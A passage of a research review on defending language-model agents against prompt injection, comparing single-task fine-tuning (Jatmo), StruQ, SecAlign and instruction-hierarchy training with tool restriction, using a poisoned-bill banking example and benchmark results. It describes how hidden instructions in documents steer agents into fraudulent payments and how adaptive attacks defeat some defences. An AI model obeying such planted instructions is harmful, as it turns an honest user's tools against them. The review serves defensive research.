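# Fine-tuning and tool restriction as defences against prompt injection, and when a narrow task makes them work

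## What prompt injection is and where the two defences act

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows an instruction that neither its user nor its developer gave. The term dates from 2022. Most research on agents now concerns the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the software but puts the text in an email, web page or document that the model later opens for someone else. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that gets a recruiter's screening model to approve it.

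In a prompt injection, the user and the developer are both honest, and a third party supplies the poisoned data. This differs from jailbreaking, in which the user works against the company that made the model by persuading the model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction may also look innocent. A request to send money is not harmful in itself, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop such an injection.

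Developers have two broad kinds of defence, and both work best on narrow tasks. They can fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples so that it ignores instructions planted in data. Or they can restrict its tools, the functions it can call to do things like read files or send payments, so that it can do little damage if it does obey an attacker.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

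An application usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. Older systems also mixed commands with data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to payphones, whose network carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who played a 2600 Hz tone into the handset could call for free. The best-known case in software is SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the visitor's input arrives, so the database cannot read that input as a command.

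The fix for SQL injection does not carry over easily to prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. David C goes further, saying that the model only predicts the next token and has no distinction inside it between data and instructions.

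Instruction tuning makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection. A base model is trained only to continue text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions, so it may well respond to a question with another question. Developers instruction-tune it by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. Chen and colleagues call this step "a core contributor" to the vulnerability, because the model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input.

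Developers mark the boundaries in current models with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those tags register inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then tagged real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still scored the text as 76–88% "user" and at most 20% "tool", because the style of the messages outweighed the tag.

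The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, attacks worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The four models probed were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. The proof leaves open how rare failures can become, which is what most of the practical dispute is about.

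### The agent loop, with a poisoned bill

An agent is a language model run in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. Take a banking assistant with four tools, which let it read files, list transactions, send email and send money. A user gives it a file and types "summarise this bill". The bill comes from an attacker, who has hidden in it an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps, and the banking assistant goes through them like this:

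1. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Security researchers generally treat both as trusted.
2. Some agents fetch reference material from a database. Outside text can enter at this point if an attacker has tampered with the database. The banking assistant skips this step.
3. The model may reason in writing about what to do.
4. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In this case it names the file-reading tool and the bill's file name.
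5. Ordinary software executes the call.
6. The result comes back and joins everything else in the model's context. **This is where the attacker's text enters.** The loop then returns to step 2.

On the second pass, the model chooses its next action with the bill now in its input. It should write the summary and stop. If the injection works, the model instead writes a call to the money-sending tool with the attacker's account number as an argument, and the software at step 5 executes that call as it would any other.

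The attacker needed only the ability to send someone a bill, not access to the bank, the model or the user's device. Attacks of this kind also occur outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

If the request is instead "pay this bill", the loop is the same, but the assistant has to send money and take the payee and the amount from the document the attacker wrote.

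### Whether the model obeys, and what obeying can achieve

Fine-tuning acts at step 4, by making the model less likely to write the attacker's tool call after reading the hidden instruction. Tool restriction acts between steps 4 and 5, in software that the model's output cannot override. It limits what can happen after the model writes the call, but doesn't change how likely the model is to write it.

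If p is the probability that the model obeys a poisoned bill and L is the loss when it does, the expected loss per bill is p × L. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 2%, L is $500 and 1,000 poisoned bills arrive with the request "summarise this bill". The assistant makes about 20 fraudulent payments, costing about $10,000. Fine-tuning that cuts p to 0.2% reduces the loss to about $1,000. If the developer instead disables every tool except file reading whenever the user asks for a summary, the assistant makes no fraudulent payments during the task, even if p is 100%. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, which may matter a good deal if the user acts on it.

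When the task is "pay this bill", the developer can disable email and the transaction list but must keep the money-sending tool, which is the tool the attacker wants. A within-tool hijacking is an attack that uses a permitted tool with a target or content of the attacker's choosing. A list of permitted tools does not prevent it, so L stays at $500 and the user's protection depends on p again, unless some further check covers the payee. Fine-tuning is also harder for this task, because the model must take the account number from the bill while ignoring any instruction in the same bill to pay a different account.

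### The parts of a narrow task

A task is narrow when the developer can fix the instruction and the output format, and predict which tools the agent will use and with what arguments, before the agent reads any untrusted data. A task can be narrow in one of these respects and open in another, as these requests to the banking assistant show.

| Request | Instruction | Tools | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
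| "Is this bill overdue, yes or no?" | Fixed | Read file | Known: the file name | One of two words |
| "Summarise this bill" | Fixed | Read file | Known: the file name | Free text |
| "Pay this bill" | Fixed | Read file, send money | Payee and amount come from the bill | A payment and a confirmation |
| "Do whatever this letter asks" | Set by the letter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A fixed instruction lets developers train a model for that one job only. If the tools the job needs are predictable, software can switch off all the others, and if the arguments are predictable, software can check them too. With a fixed output format, a hijacked model can do little beyond giving a wrong answer. On the yes-or-no question, the most an attacker can do is turn a "yes" into a "no".

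Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests in much the same way in *AutoDojo*. Fully specified requests name both the action and its parameters. "Param-open" requests, such as "pay this bill", name the action but leave the parameters to the content. "Action-open" requests leave the action to the content as well. Attacks succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the other two kinds. Ma and colleagues add that everyday requests to agents tend to be the less specified kinds, because people delegate to avoid spelling things out.

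### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Many of the figures in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. One user task is to pay a bill stored as a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

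The benchmark pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there. The bank setting has 16 × 9 = 144 security cases, and the four settings have 629 cases in total, from 97 user tasks. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases in the later version 1.2.1. All the added cases are in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 to 560. The workspace makes up 59% of the newer total, compared with 38% of the original, so overall scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

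To grade a run, AgentDojo uses ordinary code that inspects the model's output and the state of the simulated setting before and after. Debenedetti's team avoided using a language model as the judge, since an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task correctly.
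- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two need not add up to 100%. An agent can fail at both jobs, or it can summarise the bill properly and also send the money. The original definition of utility under attack excludes runs with such side effects, but according to *SecOPD*, the measures as the benchmark reports them are not mutually exclusive.

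None of the three measures is very informative on its own. In the 2024 tests, the model Command R+ had an attack success rate of under 1%, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks even when there was no attack. It was too weak to carry out most instructions, including the attacker's. GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks, and 48% of the attacks on it succeeded. A defence can likewise achieve a very low attack success rate by making the agent refuse most of its work.

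AgentDojo also has a bias that matters for narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly contain tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. Such tasks favour defences that block or ignore what the agent reads as it works, so a good score may not carry over to work in which the agent has to learn from a document what to do next.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker designs an attack around a known defence, or revises it after seeing the results. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start against relying on static attacks, because a defence that stops any particular one is very easy to build. They intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks, but much of the later work has used only the attacks that came with it.

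Ma and colleagues tested defences with an automated adaptive attacker that cannot see the model or the defence and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker had a 28% success rate against it. Five defences kept the static attack's success rate near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls, also held against the adaptive attacker.

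The success rate of an injection also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment produced no successes. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 98% by the 20th, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some cases and rarely in others. Newer models do much better. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

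### The main positions

Results like those for Opus 5 encourage people who want to fix the model itself. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)*, argue that developers can mark off the data with reserved separators and train the model to follow only the instruction outside the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, by contrast, argues that nothing inside the model can enforce this separation, so software outside the model must. David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable", limiting its actions with conventional safeguards, and not using one at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose giving up on agents that can do arbitrary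 tasks and building ones in which untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any consequential action.

Tool restriction also has doubters. One is Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, whose talk is reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Fogel wants live monitoring and rapid containment added to it, because in some attacks the list of approved commands already contained everything the attacker needed.

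## Training a model to do a single task

Many applications send a model the same instruction every time and change only the accompanying text. A shop that summarises customer reviews, for example, has one prompt written by its developer and a stream of reviews from strangers. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023), short for "jack of all trades, master of one", presents a defence for this kind of application. In the shop's case, the developer would replace the general-purpose model with one trained only to summarise reviews, and would never put an instruction in its input.

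### How Jatmo builds the model

Call the developer's prompt P and the untrusted text D. An ordinary application joins the two and sends them to an instruction-tuned model M, so the answer is M(P + D). Jatmo produces a different model, F, which gives the same kind of answer from the text alone: F(D). The developer builds F in four steps:

1. The developer fixes P. For the banking assistant, it might be "Is this bill overdue, yes or no?"
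2. The developer collects sample inputs D₁, D₂ and so on. Here these would be a few hundred ordinary bills that no attacker has touched.
3. An instruction-tuned model, the teacher, answers P + Dᵢ for each sample, which gives a set of answers Rᵢ. The teacher is itself open to prompt injection, but that does no harm because the samples are clean. If correct answers already exist, the developer can use those instead.
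4. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the pairs (Dᵢ, Rᵢ), so that it learns to produce Rᵢ when it reads Dᵢ. P appears nowhere in these pairs.

A developer with no sample inputs can have GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 first writes ten varied inputs, then hundreds more, each modelled on one of the ten, and then puts them all in the same format. The single-task models reached 98% of the teacher's quality with 400 real samples, and 96% with one real sample and 800 synthetic ones. With no real samples, the method did worse on some tasks. GPT-4's invented news articles, for example, differed from real ones in style, length and layout.

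Piet et al. attribute prompt injection to two causes, and the case for Jatmo is that it removes both. Instructions and data no longer share a channel, because the input at run time contains only data. F also starts from a base model, which has not been trained to find and follow instructions. The developer fixes the operation in advance, as with a parameterised database query. StruQ and SecAlign keep a general model and train it to tell the developer's instruction from the attacker's, whereas F never has to make that distinction. Jatmo also adds no computation at run time, and it can save money because a small model is often good enough for a single task.

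### The original test

Piet's team built models for seven tasks from davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher. The attacker in their tests controlled the input text but not the prompt. The team took the ten injections that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo from HackAPrompt, a public collection of attacks, and wrote three more by hand for each task. Each injection was an instruction to output one fixed word and nothing else. They placed it at the start, at a random point in the middle, or at the end of each test input.

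The table gives the success rate of the most effective injection at each position.

| Task | Quality compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo | Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo (start / middle / end) | Attacks on the single-task model (start / middle / end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 2% lower | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2% lower | 100% / 89% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Summaries of product reviews | Same | 98% / 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 2% |
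| English to French translation | 1% lower | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| News summaries | Same | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% / 0% / 0% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89% / 84% / 85% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Similarity of two sentences | 1% lower | 99% / not tested / 100% | 0% / not tested / 0% |

On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the single-task models. Counting every attack rather than only the best ones, Piet and colleagues report 2 successes in 23,400 attacked inputs. Both were against the product-review model, and the injection that worked was much longer than the reviews around it. (The 1% for news summaries in the table implies a third success, which the count seems to leave out.)

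These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is. An attack counted as a success only if the output was the attacker's word alone. When the researchers read through the outputs for news summaries, they found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts (about 0.1%), including two in which the model wrote the word and then did its normal job. The quality scores for the summarising and translation tasks came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the models had been trained to imitate.

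This is early evidence, from December 2023. The attacks were static, and the researchers chose the public ones because they had worked against a different model. They acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

### A re-test with an automated attack generator

Two years later, *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) tested Jatmo against HouYi, a program that generates attacks with a genetic algorithm. HouYi joins a normal input, a separator and a malicious instruction, then recombines and varies the pieces over several generations. Suri and McCrae replaced its automatic rewriting with variants they produced with ChatGPT and combined systematically, so their attacker probably adapted less than the full program would.

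The task was to summarise three beauty product reviews at a time. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries for 1,500 training examples. Suri and McCrae trained three base models on them, along with GPT-3.5-Turbo as an instruction-tuned comparison. They then attacked each model with 72 prompts for each of two goals: adding a marker word to the end of the summary, and stating the current date.

| Model after training | Parameters | Adds the word | States the date | Average attack success | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
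|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 4 billion | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

The rates for the single-task models are far higher than in 2023, but the two tests differ in their base models, attacks, goals and scoring. A good summary with the attacker's word added at the end counts as a success here but would have counted as a failure in the original test.

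Even so, the re-test shows that single-task models are not immune. At the lowest rate in the table, 5.6%, 4 of the 72 prompts worked. An attacker who can post many reviews and read the published summaries can try different prompts until one works.

### Does the base model matter more than the narrow training?

The GPT-3.5-Turbo result may be the most useful in the re-test. The model was fine-tuned on the same 1,500 narrow examples as the others, with no instructions in them, and it still obeyed every injection. Piet and colleagues had predicted, without testing it, that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model would fail because "the model would already know how to interpret a multitude of tasks".

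Narrow training data alone does not seem to remove a model's existing habit of following instructions. All three models that resisted most attacks started as base models. This suggests that the starting point matters more than the narrowness of the data, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the differences between models is chance, since each model faced only 144 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 6–16% for the smaller Qwen model, 7–17% for Llama 2, 19–33% for the larger Qwen model and 97–100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The attacks were variations on each other, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be far larger for chance to explain the gap between the larger Qwen model's 25% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 100%. The sample is too small to rank Llama 2 against the smaller Qwen model.

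Model size is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Suri and McCrae list GPT-3.5-Turbo at 25 times the size of Llama 2, and a small model may ignore an injection because it isn't capable enough to carry it out. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences, some of which contained commands. Most of the models had no instruction tuning. The smallest did the task badly. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then worsened as the models started to follow the commands in the sentences. Among the large models, two series with further training after the base stage scored worst, so the study also gives some support to the base-model explanation.

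Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found something similar when they put a request to answer a question inside text for translation. The largest GPT-3 base models were easier to divert than mid-sized ones when translating from English into German or French. Llama 2 base models also got worse with size, but a single worked example in the prompt prevented this. A 175-billion-parameter base model might therefore have done much worse in the re-test than the three small ones, although hundreds of training examples could help it as the worked example helped Llama 2.

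The third possibility is output quality. The better a model's summaries matched the references, the more often it obeyed the attacker, and Suri and McCrae conclude that there is a trade-off between quality and resistance to attack. Whatever makes a model good at the task may also make it easy to hijack. But GPT-3.5 wrote the references, which gave GPT-3.5-Turbo an advantage in matching them, so its score of 0.88 is weak evidence of how good its summaries were. The original Jatmo models also resisted nearly every attack while coming within 2% of their teacher's quality, although those attacks were weaker.

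*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) reports attacks on the systems entered in a 2024 translation competition. Systems that translated clean text better tended to resist attacks better, though the relationship was weak (R² = 0.14).

The same study suggests that specialisation helps. When the text included an instruction to answer a question instead of translating it, general-purpose models gave an answer 46% of the time, compared with 26% for language models fine-tuned on translation. Even with no attack, the scoring classed 6% of outputs as answers. The comparison groups together models that started as base models and those that didn't.

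The base-model explanation looks right but is unproven. A cleaner experiment would be to train Llama 2 7B and its instruction-tuned version of the same size on the same examples, then attack both. Neither Piet's team nor Suri and McCrae did this.

### Why base models still follow some instructions

A single-task model made from a base model can still follow instructions in its input. Piet's team reasoned that it wouldn't because a base model "cannot understand instructions", but that claim is too strong. Base models learn from web text, which is full of instructions followed by someone carrying them out. Suri and McCrae cite tutorials, wikiHow and the programming forum Stack Overflow as examples. When a request appears in the input, compliance is often a likely continuation. In their tests, words associated with programming sometimes made the model write code instead of a summary, and the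 model sometimes followed instructions in other languages or a mix of languages.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the most serious challenge to Jatmo's premise. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on one narrow task at a time, such as writing poems from titles or solving school maths problems, then gave them unrelated requests, which they mostly answered. A language model judged each model's answers against those of an instruction-tuned version of that model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of these comparisons before fine-tuning, 23.7% after training only on maths problems and 22.9% after training only on poems.

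The second model, OLMo, gave similar results, although its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. Narrow training can therefore bring out a general ability to follow instructions that was already in the base model. The models trained to write out chess games were the exception. They kept doing so whatever the request, perhaps because chess openings are so predictable.

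Jatmo's near-zero attack rates may be compatible with this result because Hewitt's team made the unrelated request the model's whole input, whereas an injection usually sits inside a document that otherwise looks like the training data. They also found that the maths model kept to its trained style when a request resembled its training problems and drifted away from it when the request didn't. A review page with one hostile sentence still looks mostly like a review page, which may be why the model summarises it. This would also explain why the one injection that beat the original Jatmo models was much longer than the reviews around it. If this conjecture is correct, developers should be wary of inputs that look unlike the training samples. Hewitt and colleagues advise testing a single-task model as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot.

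Base models have also changed since 2023, which creates a practical problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" example of a model from before instruction training, and notes that newer base models may have learned from the outputs of other language models. Some developers add instruction data on purpose. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Qwen Technical Report* that they mixed it into the pretraining of the first Qwen models. If they did the same for Qwen1.5, the Qwen models in the re-test had some instruction training from the start.

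*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models on 500 maths questions with no surrounding prompt, checking whether each model answered or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the paper calls it a "nearly pure" base model.

Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, called mid-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data at this stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models get hundreds of billions of tokens of data that includes records of agents at work. A developer who wants to use Jatmo today should check how a base model was made, because a model labelled "base" may already have been trained on instructions.

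### The cost of one model per task

Jatmo needs a separate model for every prompt. A bank with 20 standard requests would have to train and test 20 models, and retrain a model whenever the bank wanted a different kind of answer from it. Jatmo can't be used for chat, because each message is a new prompt that the user may never send again.

Training a model for a recurring task has become fairly inexpensive. Piet and colleagues needed at most 400 examples per task, and as few as 10 were enough for product reviews. Suri and McCrae used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so a developer can keep one copy of the base model and swap in a small add-on for each task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, estimates that fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours and that running a 7-billion-parameter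 model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

The NVIDIA paper also argues that much of what agents do is narrow and repetitive, so developers could use small specialised models for most of it. The argument is about cost, and although the proposal seems to suit Jatmo, it would need changes to be secure. The paper recommends small models partly because they follow instructions well, an ability Jatmo is designed to avoid. It also suggests collecting training data from an agent's everyday calls, some of which may contain injections, and Jatmo's teacher is safe only on clean inputs.

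*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default, with a large one as a fallback for hard cases. An attacker might then be able to reach the large, instruction-tuned model by writing an input that looks hard.

The bigger obstacle is planning. An agent has to work out what steps a new request requires, and F's input has no place for a request. F can still do fixed jobs inside a larger program. For "pay this bill", a single-task model could extract the payee and the amount, and ordinary code could pass them to the payment tool. The model would not choose which tool runs, though it would still copy a false account number if the bill contained one. But if the user can ask for anything, some model has to interpret the request, and that model needs to be good at following instructions.

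*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes three of Jatmo's researchers, describes a way to use a single-purpose model without training a new one for each task. The model's only job is to delete injected instructions from outside text before a general model reads it. It receives the user's request along with the text because some commands belong in the text, such as the items on a to-do list that the user wants to read.

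Across three benchmarks, the filter cut average attack success from over 40% to about 2%, and the general model lost about 1% of its usefulness. The team did not test attacks automatically optimised against the filter. The filter also lacks Jatmo's advantage, since an instruction-tuned model still reads whatever the filter misses.

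## Training a general model to ignore instructions in data

A bank whose customers can ask its assistant for anything needs one model that follows instructions well but takes them only from the bank and the customer. Developers who favour training a model to do this point out that the training is done once and doesn't raise the cost of running the model. It can also help with requests such as "pay this bill", for which the assistant needs access to a dangerous tool.

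Some of these developers have become more confident as the methods have improved. *SecOPD*, which describes one of the newest methods, presents its results as a challenge to the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure".

### The instruction hierarchy

The best-known statement of the idea is OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a model could follow instructions in a web page as readily as its developer's. The paper proposes ranking messages by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the results of tool calls.

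A model trained this way should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. Wallace's team calls an instruction "aligned" if it serves the same goals as the higher-ranked instructions, and "misaligned" if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. A chatbot told to sell cars should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user tells it to become a gardening assistant.

To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the team split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as it would have without them.

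Narrow tasks make the rule much simpler. According to Wallace and colleagues, a task such as summarising has no aligned instructions in its input, because the model should summarise the text whatever it says. They also treated every instruction encountered during browsing and other tool use as misaligned, and listed this strict rule as something to refine later.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are now mainly of historical interest. Fine-tuning it with the hierarchy examples improved robustness by as much as 63% compared with fine-tuning without them, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack missing from the training data. General ability stayed about the same, but the model did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks.

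### Newer versions of the hierarchy

OpenAI has since added a separate rank for application developers, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also give the rule a precise form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

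Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule doesn't protect the user from the poisoned bill. An agent can both summarise the bill and send money to the attacker, so the instruction to send money counts. Under the 2024 definition it would not count, because it is unrelated to the user's request. A developer who relies on the newer rule needs to add a high-ranking instruction to ignore instructions in tool results.

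Guo's team trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and earns a reward for good ones. Each exercise has a simple high-ranking rule, such as "output must be valid JSON", and a short program that checks the answer. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, tests it, and revises it within a fixed budget. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't earn full marks by refusing everything. Without these requests in training, the average score on tests of over-refusal was 0.83 instead of 0.95.

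Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts that the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of static injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The model did worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Other researchers have changed the number of ranks or the source of the examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises more severe violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong answers.

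### StruQ: markers, a filter and attacked examples

StruQ appeared a few months before OpenAI's paper and is simpler. It has two ranks, prompt and data, and the model should ignore every instruction in the data. It has three parts:

1. **Reserved markers.** The application passes the prompt and the data separately, and a piece of ordinary software joins them with special tokens that appear nowhere else. Older formats marked the sections with ordinary text, which an attacker could simply type.
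2. **A filter.** The same software deletes any copy of the markers from the untrusted data. It repeats this until nothing changes, since deleting one marker can bring the two halves of another together.
3. **Training with attacked examples.** The developer starts with a base model and a standard set of instructions, data and good answers. Half of the examples stay as they are. In the other half, wherever there is a data section, the developer adds an instruction from some other example to it. The correct answer is still the answer to the original instruction.

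The planted instructions are ordinary ones placed in the data, so nobody has to write malicious text to train the model. In half of the attacked examples, the planted text also includes a fake answer to the original request, so that the model learns not to treat the task as finished.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ in 2024 on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 inputs and an attacker who tried to make the model print a particular word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 96% on the undefended models. Output quality, measured by win rate against an older OpenAI model, hardly changed, going from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

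Automated attacks did much better. TAP, which uses a second language model to write an injection for each input, succeeded 9% of the time against the protected Llama model and 36% against Mistral. GCG, which needs access to the model's weights to search for an effective string of characters, succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral. The approach that worked for TAP was usually to write an injection that fitted the user's task, and 68% of its injections were closely related in meaning to the original instruction. StruQ's training examples had paired instructions at random, so the model had seen few attacks like these.

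### SecAlign: a desired and an undesired answer

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) attribute StruQ's weakness to its training objective. StruQ trains the model to make the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the right one.

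In one training example, the instruction asks for a Python function that performs a given task, and the data describes the task, determining whether a number is prime. The developer takes a second example from the same dataset, a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and adds it to the end of the data. The desired answer is the prime-number function, and the undesired answer is "No, dinosaurs are extinct", which the dataset already contains as the correct answer to the second example. A program can build the whole training set this way, without human judges.

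The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. For each example, it minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

- x is the full input, including the planted question.
- y⁺ is the desired answer and y⁻ is the undesired one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x.
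- π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the original model gives the Python function a log probability of −20 and the dinosaur answer −15, so it is about 150 times more likely to give the attacker's answer. At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69.

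After some training, the function has a log-probability of −18 and the dinosaur answer has one of −45. The first logarithm is now 2 and the second is −30. The number inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−30) = 3.2, and the loss is −log σ(3.2) = 0.04. Nearly all of the improvement came from making the dinosaur answer less likely. StruQ's loss is just −log π(y⁺ | x), so on this example it would have gone from 20 to 18 regardless of how likely the dinosaur answer became.

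Measurements on Llama-7B fit this explanation. StruQ lowered the average log probability of the undesired answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the desired answers less likely.

The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each model in the 2024 tests, which again included GCG and used the same 208 inputs.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
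|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign didn't reduce either model's score on a general test of answer quality. Two other models lost 2 to 3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

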